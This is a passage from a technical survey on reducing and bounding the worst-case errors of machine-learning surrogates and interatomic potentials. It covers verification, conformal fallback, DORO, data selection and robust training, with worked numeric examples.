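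More random tests helped little. Roy and colleagues tried 100,000 random combinations on one model from each of four tasks, and the largest error was only 47–68% of the one the search had found. The number of settings partly explains this. If a bad combination requires each of the 32 settings to be in a particular quarter of its range, a random draw has about a 5 in 10²⁰ chance of hitting it.

In a heat-exchanger task, 11 of the 39 models appeared to meet a 1% limit on error in the mean pressure when tested on 1,000 random combinations, but for each of them the search found a combination with a larger error. Nuclear safety analysts often use a much smaller sample, taking the largest of 59 results as a limit that at least 95% of cases will meet, with 95% confidence. This uses the same calculation as before, with 0.95⁵⁹ just under 0.05. The search also found an error above this limit for all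 39 models.

The random tests correctly showed that, for each model, a random combination has at most a 0.37% chance of being as bad as the one found by search. That may be enough if every processor varies independently, but it is less reassuring if one badly adjusted machine could give a whole batch the same bad settings. Roy and colleagues simulated all the hardware and chose representative tolerances, so the ratios may differ for real devices. A search also gives only a lower limit on the worst error, because a worse combination may exist.

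### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that no error in a domain exceeds τ. Instead of testing individual points, it covers the whole domain with mathematical bounds. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, apply it to networks that approximate the equations of motion of systems such as a jet engine or a spacecraft. They train each network to minimise

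mean error + 0.001 × maximum error,

with both taken over a batch of sampled inputs. The weight of 0.001 looks negligible, but in most of their tests a batch contained 4,096 inputs, so each one had a weight of only about 0.00024 in the mean. The worst input therefore had roughly five times as much influence as any other. Mathiesen and colleagues report that adding the maximum greatly reduced the number of samples that training needed.

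After training, the verifier covers the domain as follows:

1. Divide the domain into boxes.
2. In each box, approximate the true function by its tangent at the centre, and calculate how far the function could depart from the tangent within the box.
3. Use Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, to look for an input in the box where the network could be more than τ away from a value that these bounds allow.
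4. If there is no such input, certify the box. If there is one, compute the true function there. An error above τ is a genuine violation. Otherwise the bounds were too loose, so split the box in two and return to step 2.

The parabola y = x² shows why splitting helps. Suppose a network approximates it between 0 and 1 with two straight pieces, x/2 − 1/32 up to x = 1/2 and 3x/2 − 17/32 after that, and the error limit is 0.1. Over the whole range, the tangent at the centre and the chord between the endpoints show only that the parabola is between x − 0.25 and x. With these bounds, the true value at x = 1/2 could be as high as 0.5. The network's output there is 0.22, so the verifier can't rule out an error of 0.28. The actual error is 0.03, so the bounds are too loose to confirm that the limit holds.

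After a split at x = 1/2, the tangent in the left half shows that the parabola is between x/2 − 1/16 and x/2. The network's output is midway between these bounds, so its error can't exceed 1/32, or about 0.03. The same calculation works in the right half. The verifier has proved that the limit holds at every point between 0 and 1, using only two boxes.

In the main experiments, Mathiesen and colleagues certified ten networks with three layers of 64 neurons and up to seven inputs. Certifying each network took between 0.35 and 95 seconds on a desktop computer. An older verifier, dReal, did not finish eight of them within an hour.

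In another test, a network broke the error limit in some cases despite a low average error. It had two inputs and predicted the next 50 states of a simple system. Its MSE on validation data was 0.002, so its RMSE was about 0.045, less than half the limit of 0.1. The verifier certified 99.03% of the domain but found 29 violations, all from two starting points near a corner. Such a result is still useful because an operator can restrict the network to the certified region.

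As with Bemporad's global search, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. With seven inputs, halving each box along every input multiplies the number of boxes by 128. The verifier reduces the computation by checking each output separately and splitting boxes mainly along the inputs that cause its curvature, but this helps less when the output depends on all the inputs in a complicated way.

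Larger networks are also slow to verify. Mathiesen and colleagues compressed a network with 4.2 million parameters into one with about 67,000, then checked that the two never differed by more than 0.6. Although the networks had only three inputs, the check used 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours. The 0.6 limit applies only to the difference between the networks, so the small network can be off by more than 0.6 where the large one is wrong.

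Verification also requires a way to bound the true function throughout each box. A formula usually provides one, and a known Lipschitz constant provides a looser one, but a table of measurements alone does not provide any. With such a bound, the verifier covers every point in the box, whereas Bemporad's global search evaluates the function only at selected points. The proof applies only to the function that the engineer supplied. If the equations describe a real jet engine poorly, a network's predictions can be within τ of the equations but much further from the engine's actual behaviour.

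### Falling back to an exact method

If the slow calculation that produced the training data is still available, the surrogate doesn't have to meet the error limit everywhere. The system can compute a score for each input that estimates how doubtful the surrogate's prediction is, and run the slow calculation instead when the score reaches a threshold. The system must be able to compute the score without knowing the true answer. Common choices are the disagreement between several models and the input's distance from the training data.

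A single uncertainty threshold is hard to set for structures of different sizes. Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, studied scores that combine the uncertainty of every atom in a structure. The mean over all atoms can miss a local defect in a large structure, because the few affected atoms barely change it. The maximum grows with the number of atoms even when the structure has no defect. If each atom has a one in 10,000 chance of a score above the threshold, the maximum will exceed it in about 1% of structures with 100 atoms but 63% of those with 10,000. These are not necessarily false alarms, since the most uncertain atoms in the large structures did have larger force errors. But a fixed threshold could send almost every large structure to density functional theory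 (DFT), which takes the most computing time for large structures.

Ryu and colleagues set the threshold with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from controlling the frequency of misses to controlling an average loss. They tested the method on eight combinations of a molecular dataset and an interatomic potential. For each combination, they used 40% of the molecules to train small networks that predict the potential's errors from the atoms' positions and elements, another 20% to calibrate the threshold, and the remaining 40% to test it. The predicted score combines the energy error, the average force error and the largest force error.

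The user chooses how much error to tolerate, as a fraction of the average total error per molecule in the fitting data. The calibration then finds the highest threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration molecules + B)/(n + 1) ≤ the tolerated loss,

where n is the number of calibration molecules and B is the largest loss that one molecule can have. A molecule's loss is the total error, after capping, of those of its structures that keep the potential's prediction. Adding B allows for the possibility that the next molecule is as bad as it could be. When Ryu and colleagues left it out and used between 5 and 100 calibration molecules, the loss exceeded the tolerated level in about half of the trials.

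If the new molecules are exchangeable with the calibration molecules, the expected loss on a new one is at most the tolerated loss. This holds even if the error predictor is poor, because a poor predictor only makes the system run more DFT calculations. The table shows the share of structures that needed DFT when the tolerated fraction was 30%, averaged over the eight combinations.

| Basis for the score | Structures sent to DFT |
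|---|---|
| The true errors, known only in hindsight | 54.4% |
| Errors predicted from the structure | 57.8% |
| Disagreement among three potentials | 61.9% |
| A network trained on that disagreement | 67.5% |
| Random numbers | 71.6% |

The predictor saved 42% of the DFT calculations. Perfect knowledge of the errors would have saved only 46%, partly because the errors on one dataset, COMP6, were spread quite evenly. The worst 10% of its molecules accounted for only about 15% of the total error. Disagreement between the three potentials was a poor guide to the errors on this dataset because they were trained on DFT calculations whose settings differed from those in COMP6, so they tended to make the same errors.

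The QCML dataset posed the opposite problem for one potential, MACE-OFF23(M). A handful of catastrophic errors, including the force error of 2.5 × 10⁷ eV/Å, accounted for almost all of the total error. Conformal risk control requires the loss to have an upper limit, so Ryu and colleagues capped the error of each structure. The cap affected at most 0.16% of structures but removed 97% of the total error on QCML from the calculation. Under the resulting guarantee, a catastrophic error counts the same as an error at the cap.

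In practice, the system caught the catastrophic cases. At a tolerated fraction of 30%, the largest force error left in any of the eight combinations was 50.3 eV/Å, on a dataset other than QCML. That is far smaller than the QCML errors but still large enough to ruin a simulation. Simple disagreement worked better than the structure-based predictor on this combination, probably because one potential had failures that the others did not share.

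A strict error limit makes it necessary to fall back on DFT much more often. Ryu and colleagues also counted a violation whenever a structure's energy was off by more than 1 kilocalorie per mole or its largest force error exceeded 0.1 eV/Å. Keeping the expected number of violations to 0.1 per molecule required DFT for 97.5–99.9% of the structures, so the potential replaced very few DFT calculations.

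The savings also leave out the DFT calculations needed for fitting and calibration. With these included, a single batch of molecules took 1.17 to 2.07 times as much computation as running DFT on every structure. The method began to save computation overall after two to four similar batches. An error predictor fitted to one dataset worked poorly on another, even after recalibration, so a new kind of molecule requires repeating most of the initial work.

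Correcting only some of the structures can make a result worse. A potential often overestimates or underestimates the energies of all the shapes of one molecule by a similar amount, and this shared error cancels when a chemist compares them. If DFT replaces only some of the energies, the error no longer cancels. On COMP6, the mixed system was worse than the potential alone at picking each molecule's most stable shape. A user who needs that choice to be right can use the same method to calibrate the threshold directly on it.

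## When training on the worst errors fails, and what else reduces them

A model may still make unacceptable errors after training that concentrates on the worst cases. Those cases may have been recorded incorrectly, there may be too few of them to learn from, or the model may be flexible enough to fit every training example. Putting even more weight on the worst cases fixes none of these problems. Different training data or a better architecture can sometimes reduce the largest errors without raising the average.

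### Mislabelled data

Recording mistakes tend to produce large errors, so they make up a larger share of the worst errors than of the data as a whole. If 1% of the recorded values are wrong and all of them are among the worst 5% of errors, they make up a fifth of the cases that CVaR training uses. In the five-value example, if the 10 should have been a 0, the minimax answer is off by 5 for every value, while the median is exactly right.

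Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, studied the effect in classification by training a small network on 5,049 cases to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. CVaR training was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data. They then removed the 200 cases with the largest losses, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining data, CVaR training was stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but CVaR training became much less accurate and unstable again.

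The removal test is weak evidence on its own because deleting the hardest cases makes the tail easier whether or not their labels were wrong. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers introduced those mistakes themselves.

Their remedy, also called DORO, discards suspected mistakes before it weights the tail. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example in the batch and sort the losses.
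2. Ignore the examples with the largest losses, up to a chosen share ε of the batch.
3. Compute the CVaR of the remaining losses.
4. Adjust the model to reduce it.

Suppose ten recorded values are eight 0s, a genuine 10, and a 100 that should be 0. The constant with the lowest maximum error is 50. If the method ignores the worst 10% of cases, the 100 drops out and the best constant is 5, which is the minimax answer for the true values. If it ignores the worst 20%, the 10 drops out too, and the best constant is 0, which misses the genuine case by 10.

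The method also depends on mistakes having larger errors than genuine rare cases. If the false value were 8 instead of 100, ignoring the worst 10% would remove the genuine value of 10. The best constant would then be 4, and its error on the genuine value would be 6, compared with an error of 5 if the method ignored nothing.

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on three classification tasks. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of cases, such as one sex or race, for which it was least accurate.

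| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Blond hair in photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO did better than plain CVaR every time, and its accuracy fluctuated less during training. But it has an extra setting to tune, ε, which may explain some of the gain. Zhai and colleagues also chose the final models using validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels. On the photographs, the best ε in one test was 0.5%. They suspect this is close to the true share of bad labels, but an engineer would not normally know that share in advance.

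DORO's CVaR on clean data also provably exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times σ√ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the mean squared loss. No method can improve on this rate. The guarantee for individual groups is much weaker, because its upper bound on a group's average loss is never below 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where α is the smallest group's share of the data. If bad labels and the smallest group each make up 1% of the data, this is about 30σ, which is too high to be useful.

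*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a smoother DRO method, which still gives outliers too much weight even though it does not optimise the worst case directly. Reducing the weight of cases is gentler than discarding them. In *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Talak, Georgiou and colleagues alternate between training the model and updating each example's weight, which they interpret as the probability that the example is sound. They used this method to reconstruct images of a scene after corrupting 80% of the training pixels. Like other robust statistics, the method also reduces the weight of genuine extremes.

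### Corrupted training data and later shifts

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* criticises DORO because nobody has proved that its algorithm comes close to minimising its objective. It also criticises methods that handle corrupted training data by enlarging the uncertainty set. When the allowed shift shrinks to zero, one such method becomes a form of CVaR that ignores the easiest fraction ε of the data, whereas a robust estimate would ignore the hardest. With squared errors and ε = 20%, that method moves the best constant for the five values from 2 to 2.5, towards the suspect 10.

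The paper instead treats the two problems separately. An adversary replaces a share ε of the training examples with any examples it chooses. After training, the inputs may shift by an average distance of up to ρ. The aim is to keep the average loss low under the worst such shift of the clean data.

Squared error can't be used here because its worst case is infinite. For a linear model with slope β, an opponent could move a share 1/M of the inputs by ρM and leave the rest alone. Those errors would grow by about |β|ρM, adding about β²ρ²M to the MSE, which increases without limit as M grows. With absolute error, the same move adds at most ρ|β| for any M, so the worst-case loss is the average absolute error on clean data plus a penalty of ρ|β|. The Huber loss behaves similarly.

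Minimising this loss is still difficult when the data are corrupted. Each training step needs an average of the inputs, each multiplied by a number that reflects how strongly its example affects the fit. The loss limits the size of that number, and so limits the effect of a false outcome. A false input could still distort the average, so the algorithm uses a robust estimate of the mean instead.

With enough data, the result is within a constant times √ε of the best possible worst-case loss, where ε is the share of corrupted data, so quadrupling that share doubles the bound. The bound also grows with the size of the best model's coefficients. The guarantee covers average loss, and the method does not give genuine rare cases more weight. For the five values with absolute error, it would aim for the median, 0, even if the 10 were real.

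### Models that fit every training example

If a network fits every training example exactly, its mean, CVaR and maximum error on the training data are all zero and cannot be lowered further. The network may still make large errors on new inputs.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) described this problem for classification in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*. Their method, group DRO, divides the training data into known groups and minimises the average loss of the worst one. Large networks could fit nearly all the training examples in every group, so group DRO had little left to improve, but the networks could still do badly on rare groups in the test data. Group DRO helped much more when the researchers also penalised large weights more strongly or stopped training early, because the networks could then no longer fit nearly all the training examples.

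The same thing can happen in regression. Suppose a linear model has more coefficients than training examples, and gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero. The gradient of each squared error is a multiple of that example's inputs, so the coefficients are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one set of coefficients of this form fits every example exactly. Giving an example 20 times as much weight therefore changes the path of training but not the final model.

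For a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and outcome 5, the coefficients end at 1 and 2 whatever the example's weight. Adding a penalty of 5 times the sum of the squared coefficients makes the result depend on the weight, with an error of 2.5 at a weight of 1 and 0.24 at a weight of 20. With more examples, fitting one more closely would usually increase the errors on others.

There is less evidence from neural-network regression. In the age-prediction experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, methods that limited the training errors did little to reduce the much larger errors on the test photographs. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not test it directly, because the networks did not fit the training data exactly.

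Besides using a penalty or early stopping, an engineer could base the weights on errors that the network makes on examples it was not trained on. One way is to divide the data into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. This gives every example a realistic error but requires several training runs. It also does not separate genuine cases from mislabelled ones.

### Too few examples in the tail

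With 1,000 training examples, the worst 1% is only ten examples, and another sample of the same size would contain a different ten. The average error over ten examples is therefore a noisy estimate of the true CVaR.

The size of the noise is easy to calculate if the absolute errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, as they do for Laplace residuals of that average size. The variance of the mean over n examples is 1/n. To estimate the average of the worst share p, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula averages the excess over a threshold and divides by p. The excess is zero for all but a share p of the cases, and its variance is 2p − p². Dividing by p²n gives

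variance of the CVaR estimate ≈ (2/p − 1)/n.

When CVaR is the average of the worst 1% of errors, its estimate has 199 times the variance of the estimated mean. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.03 for the mean and 0.45 for the CVaR, whose true value is 5.6.

Training then tends to favour models whose tails look better than they are, another case of the winner's curse. With ten equally good models and independent estimates, the lowest estimate of the mean is too low by 0.05 on average, and the lowest estimate of the CVaR is too low by 0.7. Gradient descent can choose among far more than ten models, and their estimates are not independent because they share the same data, but the bias is in the same direction.

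For this reason, it can be better to train on a larger share of the data than the share that matters. In Laguel and colleagues' superconductor experiment, training on the worst 20% gave a better trade-off than training on the worst 5%. In the blond-hair task, the smallest group made up 0.8% of the photographs, but Zhai and colleagues got the best results for the worst group when DORO trained on about 25% of the data. Noise is a plausible reason, since a batch of 100 photographs contains fewer than one from the smallest group on average.

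More tail examples would address the problem directly, because they add information and make a single false record less influential. Giving one rare example 20 times the weight adds no information, because it has the same effect as copying that example 20 times.

### Choosing more varied training data

For a fixed model and dataset, lowering the maximum error usually raises the MSE on that dataset, but this need not hold if the engineer can change the data. Chorna, Malosso and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling*, tested how the choice of training data affects interatomic potentials.

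One collection combines nearly 1.7 billion atomic structures from public datasets. When these were divided into almost 17 million cells of similar structures, just 117 cells contained half of them. A random sample of the collection therefore contains many similar structures and few unusual ones.

Their alternative is farthest point sampling, which starts with one structure and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen. The distances come from a neural network trained to reproduce the internal features of several existing potentials. The first few thousand structures chosen cover the collection coarsely, and later ones fill in the gaps. The greatest distance from any structure to its nearest chosen one is at most twice what it would be with the best possible selection of the same size.

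A small d helps to control the maximum error, by the same Lipschitz argument as in Bemporad's search. If the error can change by at most K per unit of distance, no structure in the collection can have an error larger than the largest training error plus Kd. K is unknown for a real potential, so the argument explains why the method should help but does not give a usable bound.

Chorna and colleagues trained potentials on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 structures, chosen either at random or from the top of the hierarchy. They tested both kinds on 2,000 random structures and 2,000 from the hierarchy. They measured the mean absolute error, the RMSE, the maximum error and the eighth-order error, which is the eighth root of the average of |r|⁸. The eighth-order error is very sensitive to extreme errors. For example, if 999 errors are 1 and one is 10, the RMSE is 1.05 and the eighth-order error is 4.2.

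On the measures that emphasise extreme errors, the hierarchical training sets gave results up to ten times better than random selection, even though their smaller structures provided only about a sixth as many atomic forces. Random selection was competitive on the mean absolute force error and gave lower mean errors on the random test structures, but its errors on unusual structures were very large.

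Choosing varied data also gives rare cases more weight, so there is still a trade-off. Whether the average error rises depends on the mix of structures in the test set. Chorna and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of sample, or choosing each cell with a probability proportional to a power of its population. With a power of 0.5, a cell with a million structures is 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as a cell with one, instead of a million times.

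They also tried two ways of reducing errors further. The first was to fine-tune an existing potential on the 20,000 hierarchical structures. Compared with training from scratch, this cut the mean absolute force error from 0.58 to 0.19 eV/Å, but raised the eighth-order error from 5.3 to 5.7 and the maximum error from 22.2 to 24.9.

The other approach was to train the potential to predict only the difference between the results of a simpler quantum-mechanical calculation and a more accurate one. In a separate test on varied structures, predicting the accurate forces directly gave a mean absolute error of 0.38 eV/Å and a maximum of 17.9. Predicting the difference reduced these to 0.06 and 4.3. However, every prediction then requires the simpler calculation, which is still much slower than a learned potential.

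### Changing the architecture

A better architecture can reduce both average and extreme errors if the old one could not represent some cases well. Leonardi, Bonev and Riesen (2026), in *MARA*, added a module of the same name to the interatomic potential MACE, in which each atom collects information from its neighbours. The module multiplies each neighbour's contribution by a weight that depends on the neighbour's direction and distance, which it represents using 32 points on a sphere. Leonardi and colleagues kept MACE's usual training procedure, so the results do not depend on extra emphasis on the largest errors.

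They compared the two versions on ten small molecules. MARA reduced the mean absolute force error for every molecule, by about 6% on average. It cut the 99% quantile by 5.51% and the maximum error by 15.12% on average, although the maximum rose for one molecule, naphthalene. The next table shows three of the ten molecules, then two larger systems from another test with 10,000 training examples each.

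| System | Mean absolute force error | 99% quantile | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malonaldehyde | −5.3% | −2.8% | −35.4% |
| Uracil | −5.0% | −1.6% | −21.7% |
| Naphthalene | −3.3% | −4.1% | +7.5% |
| Docosahexaenoic acid (DHA) | −4.9% | −4.7% | +10.4% |
| DNA base pairs | −5.1% | −5.6% | −7.4% |

The mean and the 99% quantile improved consistently, but the maximum varied widely, probably in part because it depends on a single case in each test set. The evidence that MARA reduces the tail is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces the worst error for any particular molecule.

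The module has other drawbacks. The mean energy error rose by 19–37% for four of the ten small molecules, although it fell on average across all ten. In one test, the module increased computing time by about 16%. It also needs enough training data. With only 100 training examples, it slightly increased both the mean force error and the 99% quantile for the DNA base pairs.

### Tuning pessimism and optimism together

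An engineer may face mislabelled data, a small sample and a later shift in the inputs all at once. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, combine methods for these problems in one training procedure. Each batch goes through four stages:

1. Add variety, either by adding noise to the inputs or by Mixup, which blends pairs of examples.
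2. Shift the inputs slightly to raise or lower the loss.
3. Adjust the labels to allow for possible mistakes.
4. Weight the examples with a positive or negative tilt.

Stages 2 to 4 can each be pessimistic, neutral or optimistic, and the engineer can switch off any stage. For example, training could be optimistic about doubtful labels and pessimistic about future inputs. An automated search tries different combinations of these settings at different strengths, then picks the version that does best on validation data.

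Some combinations add nothing. In least-squares regression, Mixup on its own leaves the best model unchanged. Its objective is

(1 − 2c) × MSE + 2c × (mean residual)²,

where c is between 0 and ½ and depends on how strongly Mixup blends the examples. The model with the lowest MSE already has a mean residual of zero if it includes an intercept, so it minimises both terms. Noise added to the inputs acts as a ridge penalty, and applying Mixup first only makes that penalty stronger. If every blend from 0 to 100% is equally likely, c is 1/6 and the penalty is effectively 1.5 times as strong. The engineer could get the same model by adding more noise. Hanselle and colleagues show that this redundancy can disappear with other losses or models, so it may not apply to neural networks.

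In one test, Hanselle and colleagues used reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences so that developers can use the scores to train it. They trained the reward models on comparisons of how helpful two answers were, then tested them on comparisons of how harmless two answers were. They chose the settings using either held-out helpfulness comparisons or half of the harmlessness comparisons, and reserved the other half for testing. The table shows the share of pairs that the models ranked incorrectly.

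| Training method | Settings chosen on helpfulness | Settings chosen on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Tilted weights | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Noise added to inputs | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Worst-case input shifts | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Single method chosen by validation | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| Combination chosen by validation | 47.4% | 32.1% |

Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so ordinary training had taught the model almost nothing that carried over to harmlessness. Tilted weights did not help. The best combination reduced the error to 32.1%, but only when the search could use harmlessness data. Results on helpfulness were a poor guide to results on harmlessness, so with only helpfulness data the search chose a combination with an error of 47.4%, when adding noise alone would have given 38.8%.

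Image classification gave a similar but less extreme result. Hanselle and colleagues trained networks on clean images, tested them on one type of corruption, such as blur, and chose the settings using other types of corruption. The best single method had a 16.7% error, and the best combination had 14.8%. Tilted weights alone again made almost no difference. In a related comparison, combining more than three methods gave no further improvement.

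These tests count wrong classifications and rankings, so they do not measure how large the errors are. For regression, the search would need a validation measure of the error tail, such as the 99% error quantile, and enough examples from the conditions in which the model will be used to estimate it reliably.
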